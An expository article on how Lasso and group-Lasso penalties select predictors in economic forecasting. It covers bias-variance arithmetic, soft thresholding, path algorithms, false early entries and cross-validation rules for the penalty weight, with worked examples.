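# How Lasso and group-Lasso penalties choose predictors in forecasting, and how far the choice depends on the penalty

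## Forecasting with many predictors and the bias-variance trade-off

The Lasso is a regression method for forecasting from many candidate variables. Like ordinary regression, it fits a linear relation between an outcome and a list of predictors, but it also penalizes the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The predictors with non-zero coefficients form the selected set. The group Lasso applies the penalty to groups of coefficients, so that each group is kept or set to zero together. A group might be one predictor's coefficients in the forecasts of several related outcomes.

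Forecasters use Lasso and group-Lasso when they have many candidate predictors relative to the number of past observations. They usually want both an accurate forecast and a short list of the variables that matter. A method can forecast accurately without identifying those variables, and fairly simple arithmetic about estimation error explains why.

### The forecasting regression

Suppose a forecaster at time t wants to know an outcome h periods ahead, say the unemployment rate in three months. The forecaster has p predictors, all known at time t, and n past observations from which to estimate their coefficients. The forecasting regression is

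$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_p x_{p,t} + u_{t+h}$$

where u is the part of the outcome that the predictors miss. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2020), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, call this a direct forecast, because the regression links today's predictors straight to the outcome h periods later. Each horizon has its own coefficients, so a predictor can matter at one month and be useless at twelve. The list may include past values of the outcome and several lags of every other series, and it grows fast: twenty series, each with its current value and three lags, already make eighty predictors.

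The β's are the coefficients of the best linear forecast from this particular list of predictors. Adding a variable to the list can change the true coefficients of the others, even when nothing in the economy has changed.

"High-dimensional" describes the number of predictors, p, relative to the number of observations, n. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, use "Big Data" in the same relative sense, for a model that is complex given the number of observations. A hundred predictors are few for a retailer with ten million transactions but many for a central bank with two hundred quarters of data. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, used 143 quarterly US series over 49 years, or 196 quarters. Adding one lag of each series to such a data set would give it far more predictors than observations.

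### Noise, bias and variance

The error of a forecast depends on the shock that hits the outcome after the forecast date, and also on the sample that happened to be available for estimation. Write f(x) for the best linear forecast at predictor values x, and f̂(x) for the forecast from estimated coefficients. Averaged over both kinds of chance, the squared error splits into three parts, as Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*:

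$$E\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \left(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x)]$$

The first part, σ², is the variance of the noise u, which no choice of coefficients can remove. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the average difference between the forecast and f(x) if the forecaster repeated the estimation on many samples. The third is the variance of the forecasts across those samples.

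Least squares, the ordinary method, chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors in the estimation sample. When the linear model is right its bias is zero, so the whole cost of estimation is variance. For independent observations and normally distributed predictors the size of this cost is known exactly. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives it as

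$$\frac{\sigma^2\,p}{n-p-1}$$

With 50 predictors and 100 observations, estimation error adds 50/49 of σ², or about 1.02 times the noise variance, which roughly doubles the expected squared error of the forecast.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives the formula in a short proof. For given predictor data X, the errors in the coefficients have covariance σ²(X′X)⁻¹. The average of (X′X)⁻¹ over samples is Σ⁻¹/(n−p−1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors. The forecast error for a new x weights the coefficient errors by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹, so each of the p predictors contributes σ²/(n−p−1). Correlation among the predictors therefore does not raise this forecast error, as long as the predictors keep moving together as they did in the sample. It does make the individual coefficients much harder to estimate, so a forecast can be accurate even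 when nobody can tell which predictors account for its accuracy.

The next table applies the formula to 100 observations. It also gives the average squared residual in the estimation sample, which is σ²(1 − p/n) under the same assumptions.

| Predictors | In-sample squared error (multiples of σ²) | Expected squared error on a new outcome (multiples of σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
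| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 4.13 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 99.0 |

A closer in-sample fit here goes with a worse forecast. Economic series are rarely independent over time, so for such data these figures are only a benchmark. Still, normal predictors are close to the easiest case. Mourtada proves that, for any distribution of the predictors, estimating the coefficients adds at least σ²p/(n−p+1) to the expected squared forecast error in the worst case, which is 0.98σ² for 50 predictors and 100 observations. This bound applies to every method when all coefficient values are possible. A smaller error can therefore be guaranteed only under some assumption about the coefficients, for example that most of them are small or that most are zero.

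When the number of predictors p exceeds the number of observations n, least squares no longer has a unique solution because there are more unknowns than equations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past outcomes perfectly, even if every predictor is pure noise, but their forecasts for new predictor values can differ widely. The forecaster needs another rule for choosing among them.

### One coefficient, worked through

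Suppose a predictor has variance one and is uncorrelated with the others, so that the squared error in its coefficient is added directly to the squared forecast error. Its true coefficient is 0.2, and the least-squares estimate is unbiased with variance 0.04 (a standard error of 0.2). The forecaster can use the estimate unchanged, shrink it part of the way toward zero, or drop the predictor.

Using the full estimate adds its variance, 0.04, to the expected squared error. Dropping the predictor sets its coefficient to zero, which has no variance but a bias of 0.2, so this also adds 0.2² = 0.04. Halving the estimate gives an average coefficient of 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance falls to a quarter of 0.04, which is also 0.01, and the total is 0.02, half of what either alternative adds.

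| True coefficient | Keep the estimate | Drop the predictor | Halve the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996), which introduced the Lasso to statistics, gives the rule that a predictor should be kept only if its true coefficient is larger than the noise in its estimate. The predictor in the second row has a true coefficient of 0.1 and does help to forecast the outcome, but the forecaster still does better without it.

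Whether to keep a predictor also depends on the sample size. With four times as many observations, the variance of the estimate would fall from 0.04 to about 0.01. Keeping the predictor with coefficient 0.2 would then add about 0.01 to the expected squared error, while dropping it would add 0.04. The borderline predictor would now clearly belong in the forecast, even though its relation to the outcome is unchanged.

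So a selected set is a poor guide to which effects are real. It can omit a predictor whose effect is small relative to the noise in estimating it, and include one that has no effect of its own but is correlated with a variable outside the set that does. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017) remark in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* that short lists of familiar variables tempt economists into structural interpretations, which a predictive model does not warrant in most cases. Stock and Watson were also sceptical, because economic series are so strongly correlated that the selection itself is unstable.

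Forecasters cannot apply Tibshirani's rule directly because it requires the true coefficient. If the true value is 0.2 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the estimate will often be near zero and often near 0.4. A practical method has to shrink coefficients or drop predictors using only the noisy estimates.

### Two penalties

Penalised regression does this by changing what the estimation minimises. In the scaling that the widely used software package glmnet follows, the coefficients minimise

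$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_t \Big(y_{t+h}-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2 + \text{penalty}$$

Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed in 1970 to deal with highly correlated predictors, uses the squared penalty (λ/2)Σβⱼ². The Lasso uses the absolute-value penalty λΣ|βⱼ|. Neither method penalizes the intercept β₀. When the penalty weight λ is 0, both are ordinary least squares. As λ rises, both pull the coefficients towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage.

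The same λ can mean different amounts of penalty in different sources because authors scale the objective differently. Masini and colleagues omit glmnet's division of the sum of squared errors by 2n, so with 100 observations a Lasso penalty weight of 20 in their notation equals 0.1 in glmnet's.

For uncorrelated predictors with variance one, ridge simply divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ. Halving the estimate in the worked example is ridge regression with λ = 1. If β is the true coefficient and v the variance of its estimate, the cost becomes

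$$\frac{\lambda^2\beta^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}+\frac{v}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

with squared bias on the left and variance on the right. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) has the general version for correlated predictors, where the same opposition holds: squared bias rises with λ and variance falls. Near λ = 0 the bias term grows only with the square of λ, while the variance term falls in direct proportion to it. A small enough amount of shrinkage therefore always lowers the error. The best amount is λ = v/β², which is 1 in the example, and it again depends on the unknown coefficient.

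The gains from shrinkage can be large. Hastie simulated 100 observations on 54 predictors that together explained 77% of the variance of the outcome, a stronger relation than in most forecasting. The least-squares coefficients were unbiased but, in Hastie's word, "wild". With a good penalty weight, the ridge coefficients were much closer to the true values.

Ridge also works when there are more predictors than observations, since it has a unique solution for any λ above zero. As λ falls to zero, this solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among all those that fit the data perfectly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, compared that limit with ridge at its best penalty weight. They found that, for uncorrelated predictors, ridge has the lower prediction error at every ratio of p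 to n. But when a few hidden factors drive all the predictors and the outcome depends on those factors, they found that the best penalty weight shrinks to zero with very many predictors.

Ridge cannot select predictors. Its pull on a coefficient weakens as the coefficient approaches zero, so every predictor keeps some weight in the forecast. The Lasso's absolute-value penalty pulls with the same strength whatever the coefficient's size, so it can reduce a coefficient to exactly zero.

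Both penalties depend on the units of measurement. Suppose an interest rate has a coefficient of 0.5 when measured in percentage points. In basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the same relation has a coefficient of 0.005 and a hundredth of the Lasso penalty, so a change of units alone could decide whether the predictor stays in the model. Forecasters usually avoid this by standardising each predictor before estimation, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should come from the estimation sample only, because figures from later periods would leak information about the future. Standardising is a convention that treats a typical movement in one predictor as equivalent to a typical movement in another. A forecaster who has reason to trust some predictors more could weight the penalty differently.

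### Where the Lasso came from

Tibshirani proposed the Lasso because he was dissatisfied with the two standard remedies of the time, subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection searched for the best small group of predictors and gave readable models, but a slight change in the data could produce a very different one. Ridge regression was more stable but kept every predictor. With the Lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", Tibshirani tried to get some of the stability of ridge regression and some of the readability of subset selection.

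The immediate inspiration for the Lasso was Leo Breiman's non-negative garotte of 1993, which multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a non-negative factor and limits the sum of the factors. The garotte therefore has the same problems as least squares when predictors are many or highly correlated. The Lasso does not use least-squares estimates as a starting point. Also in 1993, Ildiko Frank and Jerome Friedman proposed a family of penalties on |βⱼ| raised to a power q, with ridge at q = 2 and what became the Lasso at q = 1. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, trace the absolute-value penalty back to 1973, when the geophysicists Claerbout and Muir used it to recover the boundaries between underground layers from seismic recordings. According to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), signal-processing researchers arrived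 at the same penalty independently in the 1990s and called it basis pursuit.

### Sparse and dense relations

The better penalty for forecasting depends largely on how predictive power is spread across the predictors. A relation is sparse if a few predictors provide most of it, and dense if many contribute a little each.

The arithmetic of the single coefficient extends to this case. Take 50 uncorrelated predictors, each with an estimate of variance 0.04, so that keeping them all costs 2.0. In a dense relation every true coefficient is 0.2. Dropping everything also costs 2.0, no selection does any better, and halving everything costs 1.0. Now concentrate the same total predictive power in five predictors with coefficients of about 0.63, and let the other 45 be zero. Halving everything still costs 1.0, but a forecaster who knew which five to keep would pay only 0.2. Selection has a great deal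 to offer in the second case and nothing in the first. (A real method has to find the five, and pays for its mistakes.)

Tibshirani ran simulations of this kind with eight correlated predictors and 20 observations per data set. He used cross-validation, which chooses the amount of shrinkage or the number of predictors using held-out data. The entries are median squared errors, excluding the noise. The noise level differs between rows, so only entries in the same row are comparable.

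| True coefficients | Least squares | Subset selection | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large, seven zero | 2.89 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 3.53 |
| Three non-zero, five zero | 2.79 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 3.21 |
| All eight equal to 0.85 | 6.50 | 9.05 | 5.30 | 2.30 |

Ridge is clearly the most accurate method when the relation is dense, but it does worse than plain least squares in the two sparse designs. The Lasso is always close to the best method when the relation is sparse. When the relation is dense, it still improves on least squares, but its error is more than twice that of ridge. The Lasso is therefore a reasonable choice when the forecaster does not know which case applies, although it is not the best method in every case.

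Sparsity also depends on how the forecaster represents the predictors. Giannone and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on the first principal component of the predictors, the weighted average that captures most of their common movement. This relation has only one predictor when written in terms of principal components, but it is dense in the original series because the average includes all of them.

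A short selected set also does not prove that the relation is sparse. Giannone and colleagues simulated 200 observations on 100 predictors and set the Lasso's penalty weight by a formula from statistical theory. When all 100 predictors had an effect, the Lasso selected far too few, because the effects were individually small. It set them to zero even though together they had real predictive power.

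### Out-of-sample evaluation

In-sample fit improves with every added predictor, useful or not, so forecasters judge a method by its out-of-sample error, the error on data not used to estimate or tune it. For time series, the forecaster estimates the regression at date t from outcomes observed up to t, pairing each with predictors from h periods earlier. The forecaster then predicts the outcome at t + h, moves forward one period and repeats. The average squared error of these forecasts estimates the sum of noise, squared bias and variance without requiring separate estimates of each.

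Chi and colleagues credit James Stock and Mark Watson with pioneering the systematic use of such comparisons for large macroeconomic data sets in the late 1990s. In Chi and colleagues' own 2025 forecasts of the unemployment rate one month ahead, shrinkage was essential, while allowing for non-linear relations added little. Their test keeps the data in time order but ignores data revisions and staggered publication dates, so it is probably somewhat easier than real forecasting.

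Out-of-sample error measures how accurate a forecast is, not whether the method chose the right predictors. In Tibshirani's simulation with three non-zero coefficients, one version of the Lasso had a median error of 1.93, against 2.44 for subset selection, but it picked exactly the right three predictors only 2.5% of the time, against 24% for subset selection. The Lasso usually erred by adding unnecessary predictors. Its selected set contained the right three in 95.5% of cases, against 53.5% for subset selection, and leaving out a strong predictor increases the error far more than including a useless one with a small coefficient. Accuracy and selection also differed in real data. Chi and colleagues report that a 2008 comparison on macroeconomic data by De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin found the Lasso about as accurate as ridge, but its selection of predictors was unstable.

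## How the Lasso admits and drops predictors as the penalty changes

When the penalty weight λ is high enough, the Lasso sets every coefficient to zero. As λ falls, predictors enter the selected set, usually one at a time, and some later leave it. The Lasso path traces the coefficients over all values of λ, and one condition determines which predictors are selected at each point on it.

### The condition for entering and staying

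Suppose the forecaster has standardised the predictors to mean zero and variance one. The Lasso coefficients minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_t r_t^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,\qquad r_t=y_{t+h}-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j x_{j,t}$$

where r is the residual, the part of the outcome that the fitted regression leaves unexplained. Write cⱼ for the sample covariance between predictor j and the residual, which is the average of xⱼr over the n observations. At the minimum,

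$$c_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\ \text{ if }\hat\beta_j\neq 0,\qquad |c_j|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }\hat\beta_j=0$$

A selected predictor's covariance with the residual, cⱼ, equals λ in absolute value, and an unselected predictor's is no larger. Raising a positive coefficient by a tiny amount δ lowers the squared-error term by δcⱼ and raises the penalty by δλ. At the minimum these changes must cancel, so cⱼ equals λ. Moving a zero coefficient by δ in either direction adds λ|δ| to the penalty and lowers the squared-error term by at most |cⱼ||δ|, so the coefficient stays at zero unless |cⱼ| exceeds λ.

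The first predictor enters when λ falls below the largest absolute covariance between any predictor and the outcome. After that, whether another predictor enters depends on its covariance with the residual. A predictor closely related to the outcome can therefore stay out if the predictors already selected account for that relation.

The condition also limits how many predictors the Lasso can select. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) shows that if the predictors come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the Lasso has a single solution, with no more non-zero coefficients than there are observations. With 196 quarters of data and 500 candidates, the Lasso will therefore never select more than 196 predictors, even if all 500 matter.

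The Lasso may have more than one solution when predictors are discrete, such as indicators for policy regimes. In an example with five observations and ten predictors, Tibshirani ran two algorithms at the same λ. One selected three predictors and the other four, and both solutions minimised the objective. Such solutions always have the same fitted values and never give a predictor opposite signs, but which predictors are selected can depend on the software.

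### Soft thresholding

When the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, the objective splits into a separate problem for each coefficient. If b is a predictor's least-squares coefficient, its Lasso coefficient minimises

$$\tfrac12(\beta-b)^2+\lambda|\beta|$$

For positive β the derivative is β − b + λ, which is zero at β = b − λ. This solution is valid only if b is larger than λ. The negative side is the mirror image, and when |b| is no larger than λ the minimum is at zero. Together,

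$$\hat\beta=\mathrm{sign}(b)\,\max(|b|-\lambda,\,0)$$

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It moves every coefficient towards zero by the same distance, λ, and stops at zero.

Take five uncorrelated predictors, A to E, with least-squares coefficients 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, −0.08 and 0.03.

| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B |
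| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

Each predictor enters when λ drops below the size of its least-squares coefficient. The set {A, B} lasts from just under λ = 0.30 down to 0.12, while {A, B, C} lasts only from just under 0.12 down to 0.08. The width of each interval is a simple measure of how robust the selected set is to the penalty. For example, a forecaster choosing between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.25 gets A and B either way.

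This measure depends on the scale used for λ. Software usually spaces its trial values of λ by equal ratios, and on that scale {A, B, C, D}, which is selected from 0.08 down to 0.03, has a slightly wider interval than {A, B}. The measure also describes only one sample. With 100 observations and a noise variance of one, each of these coefficients has a standard error of 0.1, so another sample could easily put C ahead of B.

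Lockhart, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *A significance test for the lasso*, turned the gaps between entry points into a formal test. An ordinary significance test is misleading here because the method has already searched for the best-looking candidate. With ten useless, uncorrelated predictors, a nominal 5% test of the best one gives a false positive about 39% of the time. For uncorrelated predictors their statistic reduces to

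$$T_k=\frac{n\,\lambda_k(\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1})}{\sigma^2}$$

where λₖ is the value at which the k-th predictor enters. If the set already contains every predictor with a real effect, the statistic approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean one. In the example, again with 100 observations and unit noise variance, B has T = 5.4, a p-value of about 0.005. C has T = 0.48 and a p-value of about 0.6.

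A wide gap is evidence for a predictor, but a predictor can still matter when the gap is narrow. *Discussion* (2014), a published comment on the test, warns that the test may do poorly when the true coefficients are similar in size. If B's coefficient were 0.49 instead of 0.30, B would enter immediately after A. The statistic for A would fall from 10 to 0.5, far from significant, although A's coefficient would still be five standard errors from zero.

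### Computing the path

With correlated predictors the coefficients depend on one another, and soft thresholding each least-squares coefficient no longer gives the answer. Coordinate descent gets round this by solving for one coefficient at a time:

1. Start from any coefficients, for example all zero.
2. For one predictor, subtract from the outcome the fitted contribution of all the others.
3. Regress what remains on that predictor alone and soft-threshold the result.
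4. Go on to the next predictor, and keep cycling until the coefficients stop changing.

Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and covariances of 0.5 and 0.4 with the outcome, and let λ = 0.1. Both coefficients start at zero, and the first update sets the first one to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The second predictor's covariance with the residual is then 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so its coefficient becomes 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The next cycle gives 0.35 and 0.125, and the third gives about 0.338 and 0.131. The coefficients converge to 1/3 and 2/15.

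Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007) brought coordinate descent into wide use for the Lasso with *Pathwise coordinate optimization*. The method had existed since the 1990s, but they had thought it too simple to be competitive. It converges to the Lasso solution because the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each coefficient. To trace the path, software starts at the λ where every coefficient is zero, moves down a grid of values, and begins each new problem from the previous solution. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, report that glmnet solves the problem at 100 values of λ in under a hundredth of a second for 500 observations and 100 predictors.

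A grid of λ values can miss a set of predictors that is selected only between two grid points. Least-angle regression finds the exact values of λ at which the set changes. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) describes the method as a less greedy form of stepwise selection. Stepwise selection gives the best predictor its full least-squares coefficient before looking for the next. Least-angle regression moves that coefficient toward this value only until a second predictor has the same absolute covariance with the residual as the first. It then moves both coefficients so that their shared absolute covariance, which is λ, shrinks until a third predictor's covariance equals it, and so on.

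In the two-predictor example, the first coefficient rises from zero as the predictors' covariances with the residual fall from 0.5 and 0.4. The covariances meet at 0.3, when the first coefficient reaches 0.2. From there, both coefficients grow by two-thirds of any further fall in λ, so at λ = 0.1 they are 1/3 and 2/15, the same values that coordinate descent gave.

Least-angle regression needs one more rule to follow the Lasso path exactly. If a predictor's coefficient returns to zero, the algorithm removes that predictor from the set and continues with the others.

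### Straight lines, entries and exits

While the selected set and the signs of its coefficients stay the same, the optimality conditions are ordinary linear equations. Write X for the data on the selected predictors, y for the outcome with its mean removed and s for the list of signs. Then

$$\hat\beta(\lambda)=\left(\tfrac1n X'X\right)^{-1}\left(\tfrac1n X'y-\lambda s\right)$$

Each coefficient changes linearly with λ between points called knots, where a predictor enters or leaves the model and any of the slopes can change. In theory, ten predictors can produce a path with (3¹⁰ + 1)/2 = 29,525 linear segments, but paths from real data have far fewer.

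When predictors are uncorrelated, none of them leaves the model as λ falls. When they are correlated, a predictor can enter because of its correlation with others and leave once those others are in. Suppose P and Q are uncorrelated, R has a correlation of 0.6 with each, and the least-squares coefficients are 0.5 for P, 0.5 for Q and −0.05 for R. Because R is correlated with both P and Q, it has the largest covariance with the outcome, 0.55 compared with 0.47 for each of them. R therefore enters first, with a positive coefficient, even though it adds least to the full regression. It is the only selected predictor until λ falls to 0.35. Then P and Q enter and R's coefficient shrinks, reaching zero at λ = 0.07. R returns with a negative coefficient when λ falls below about 0.006.

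Efron and colleagues applied the Lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten predictors of how far the disease would progress in a year. Body mass index entered first, followed by a blood measurement and blood pressure. After all ten predictors had entered, another blood measurement dropped out and came back one step later, so the path took 12 steps instead of 10. In *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) attribute the change of direction in that measurement's coefficient to a strong negative correlation with a variable that entered later.

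Forecast accuracy may change little along a long stretch of the path. Efron and colleagues also simulated outcomes from an enlarged version of the diabetes data with 64 predictors. The best possible forecast explained 41.6% of the variance. Least-angle regression typically explained about 40% wherever they stopped it between 5 and 25 predictors, and the Lasso performed almost identically. Accuracy alone therefore gave little reason to prefer a list of 5 predictors to one of 25.

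### One penalty weight, two jobs

The same λ sets both the entry threshold and the amount of shrinkage. In the five-predictor example, keeping C out requires a λ of at least 0.12, which also shrinks the coefficients of A and B by 0.12. If 0.50 and 0.30 are their true values, this bias adds 2 × 0.12², or about 0.029, to the expected squared forecast error. With 100 observations and unit noise variance, the sampling noise in the two least-squares estimates adds only 0.02. Lowering λ reduces the bias but lets C and D into the model.

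Re-estimation separates the two jobs. Post-Lasso uses the Lasso only to choose the predictors and then estimates their coefficients by least squares. The relaxed Lasso, which Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2007, adds a second tuning parameter for the shrinkage. In the simplified form that Hastie and colleagues use, the coefficients are

$$\hat\beta^{\text{relaxed}}=\gamma\,\hat\beta^{\text{Lasso}}+(1-\gamma)\,\hat\beta^{\text{post-Lasso}},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1$$

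At λ = 0.2 the selected set is {A, B} whatever the value of γ:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (γ = 1) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Relaxed Lasso (γ = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Post-Lasso (γ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, proved that in sparse problems post-Lasso's error shrinks at least as fast as the Lasso's as the sample grows. This holds even if the Lasso misses some relevant predictors, because those predictors have small coefficients. They also ran simulations with 100 observations and 500 correlated predictors, five of them relevant. The two methods were about equally accurate when the effects were very weak, and post-Lasso was clearly better when they were of medium strength. When the effects were strong, discarding the small Lasso coefficients before re-estimating worked better still,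 because the Lasso had selected too many predictors.

Removing all the shrinkage can also make forecasts worse. Selection favours predictors whose coefficients happen to be too large in the sample, and shrinkage offsets some of that excess. Hastie and colleagues found that the Lasso generally forecast better than unshrunk subset selection when the predictable part of the outcome was small relative to the noise, and worse when it was large. The relaxed Lasso was about as good as the better method in both cases, and they called it the "overall winner". *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still treats it as a key benchmark.

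Economic forecasting usually involves noisy data. Hastie and colleagues regard 20% of variance explained as more typical of noisy observational data than 50%, and for financial returns they would consider even 2% huge. Full post-Lasso is therefore a risky default, and choosing γ on held-out data is safer. Re-estimating the coefficients at a given λ doesn't change which predictors are selected, so any selection mistakes remain.

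### Why false predictors enter early

Those mistakes can occur under conditions that look ideal. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 observations on 1,000 independent, normally distributed predictors. Two hundred had a true coefficient of 4, the other 800 had no effect, and the noise variance was one. The signal was so strong that ranking the predictors by the size of their least-squares coefficients would almost certainly put all 200 true ones first.

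The Lasso did much worse. Over 100 simulations, an average of 32 of the 200 true predictors (16%) entered before the first false one. By the time all 200 had entered, between 22 and 54 false predictors had also entered, making up 15% of the selected set on average.

The cause is shrinkage. Suppose the Lasso has selected all 200 true predictors but, at λ = 2, shrinks their coefficients to near 2 instead of 4. The residual variance then includes 200 × 2² = 800 from the selected predictors and only 1 from real noise. Even independent predictors are slightly correlated in a finite sample, so a useless predictor's covariance with this residual has a standard deviation of about √(801/1010), or 0.89. By chance, the covariance would exceed the threshold of 2 for about 2.5% of the 800 useless predictors, producing about 20 false entries. This rough calculation ignores some feedback between the coefficients,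 and the simulated average was nearer 35. If the residual contained only real noise, the standard deviation would be 0.03 and no useless predictors would enter.

Su and colleagues call the leftover signal "shrinkage noise". They proved that when the number of true effects grows in proportion to the number of predictors, no choice of λ gives both few false predictors and few missed ones, even if the data contain no noise. Penalising the number of predictors instead of the size of their coefficients can separate true predictors from false ones perfectly if the effects are strong enough, but the computation is often impractical.

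Least squares ranked the predictors far better in this design, but it would not have forecast well. By the formula for independent normal predictors, estimating all 1,000 coefficients from 1,010 observations adds 1000/9 (about 111) times the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error. A regression on the 200 true predictors alone would add about a quarter of the noise variance.

The Lasso can admit a false predictor sooner when more predictors have true effects. Su (2017), in *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, studied 2,000 observations on 1,800 independent predictors with enormous effects. With up to roughly 140 true predictors, nearly all of them entered before any false one. Beyond that, the first false predictor entered earlier as the number of true ones grew. Su's formula predicts that it enters about 104th when there are 200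 true predictors and 52nd when there are 320. The same formula applies to stepwise selection and least-angle regression, so the gentler steps of least-angle regression do not delay the first false predictor.

The Lasso selects predictors more accurately when very few of them matter. Earlier theory implies that, with independent predictors and strong effects, it can find exactly the right set if the number of true predictors is below about n/(2 log p), where n is the number of observations and p is the number of candidate predictors. This limit is 18 for 250 observations and 1,000 predictors, but it is only approximate in samples of realistic size. When Su and colleagues tried exactly 18 strong effects, false predictors made up 13.4% of the selected set on average by the time all 18 true predictors had entered.

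These simulations used independent predictors, but economic series are correlated. Correlation usually makes selection harder, so the results are probably optimistic for economic data. The order in which predictors enter is not a reliable ranking of their importance, even when the first few look plausible.

A better way to rank predictors is by the size of their coefficients at one well-chosen λ. Hidmi and Weinstein (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework*, review work from 2020 showing that this substantially improves the trade-off between false and missed predictors. They improve it further by ranking predictors by the estimated probability that each has no effect, given its Lasso coefficient. For both rankings, the best λ minimises the mean squared error of the coefficients, so the forecaster can estimate it by cross-validation. The forecaster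 then removes the smallest coefficients in a separate step, so λ no longer has to be chosen to remove them. The proofs again assume independent, normally distributed predictors.

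## How the penalty is set, and how different rules select different predictors

A forecaster must choose one value of λ, and that value determines which predictors are selected. Some rules estimate the forecast error at each λ and choose the λ with the lowest estimate. Others set λ high enough to keep useless predictors out. On the same data, one rule may select no predictors and another a dozen.

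### Cross-validation and the one-standard-error rule

Cross-validation estimates the forecast error at each λ by holding back part of the data. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2020), in the theory supplement to *Variable Selection and Forecasting in High Dimensional Linear Regressions*, set out the version they used for their forecasting applications:

1. Split the observations at random into ten parts of about equal size, called folds.
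2. Set one fold aside and estimate the Lasso on the other nine at each of 100 values of λ. These run in equal ratios from the value at which every coefficient is zero down to a thousandth of it.
3. Predict the outcomes in the fold set aside and record the average squared error at each λ.
4. Do the same for every other fold, and average the ten errors at each λ.
5. Take the λ with the lowest average and estimate the Lasso again on all the data.

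This minimum-error rule sets the penalty by accuracy alone, regardless of how many predictors are selected. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) notes that theory and experience both show that it selects too many.

In their glmnet software, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani suggested a correction called the one-standard-error rule. Dividing the standard deviation of the ten folds' errors at the best λ by √10 gives the standard error of their average. If the lowest average error is 1.00 and its standard error is 0.05, the rule chooses the largest λ with an average error of at most 1.05. This larger λ usually selects fewer predictors.

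The one-standard-error margin is a convention, and often a wide one. The standard error measures uncertainty in the forecast error at a single λ, but choosing between two values of λ depends on the difference between their errors. That difference can usually be estimated much more precisely, because both errors are computed from the same held-out outcomes. The rule can therefore select a λ that forecasts clearly worse in order to keep fewer predictors.

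### Validation in time order

When cross-validation assigns observations to folds at random, the Lasso may use data from 2005 and 2007 to predict 2006. This does no harm if the observations are independent, but it can mislead when outcomes overlap. If the outcome is growth over the next twelve months, measured every month, neighbouring outcomes share eleven of their twelve months, so the estimation data contain outcomes very similar to each held-out one. A model that has fitted the noise in those months will look accurate, so cross-validation tends to choose too low a λ and too many predictors.

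Validation in time order instead compares values of λ by forecasting step by step, as when measuring out-of-sample error. An expanding window keeps all earlier observations at each step, while a rolling window drops the oldest, which can help if the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed. The forecaster averages the errors for each λ and chooses the λ with the lowest average, or applies the one-standard-error rule.

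Giannone and colleagues used an expanding window to forecast monthly growth in US industrial production. They estimated their models on data from February 1960 to December 1969, forecast the twelve months of 1970, then added a year and repeated this, 45 times in all. They did this to compare methods, but a forecaster can choose λ the same way. The forecaster then needs later data to measure out-of-sample error, because the chosen λ is the one that happened to do best in the years used to choose it.

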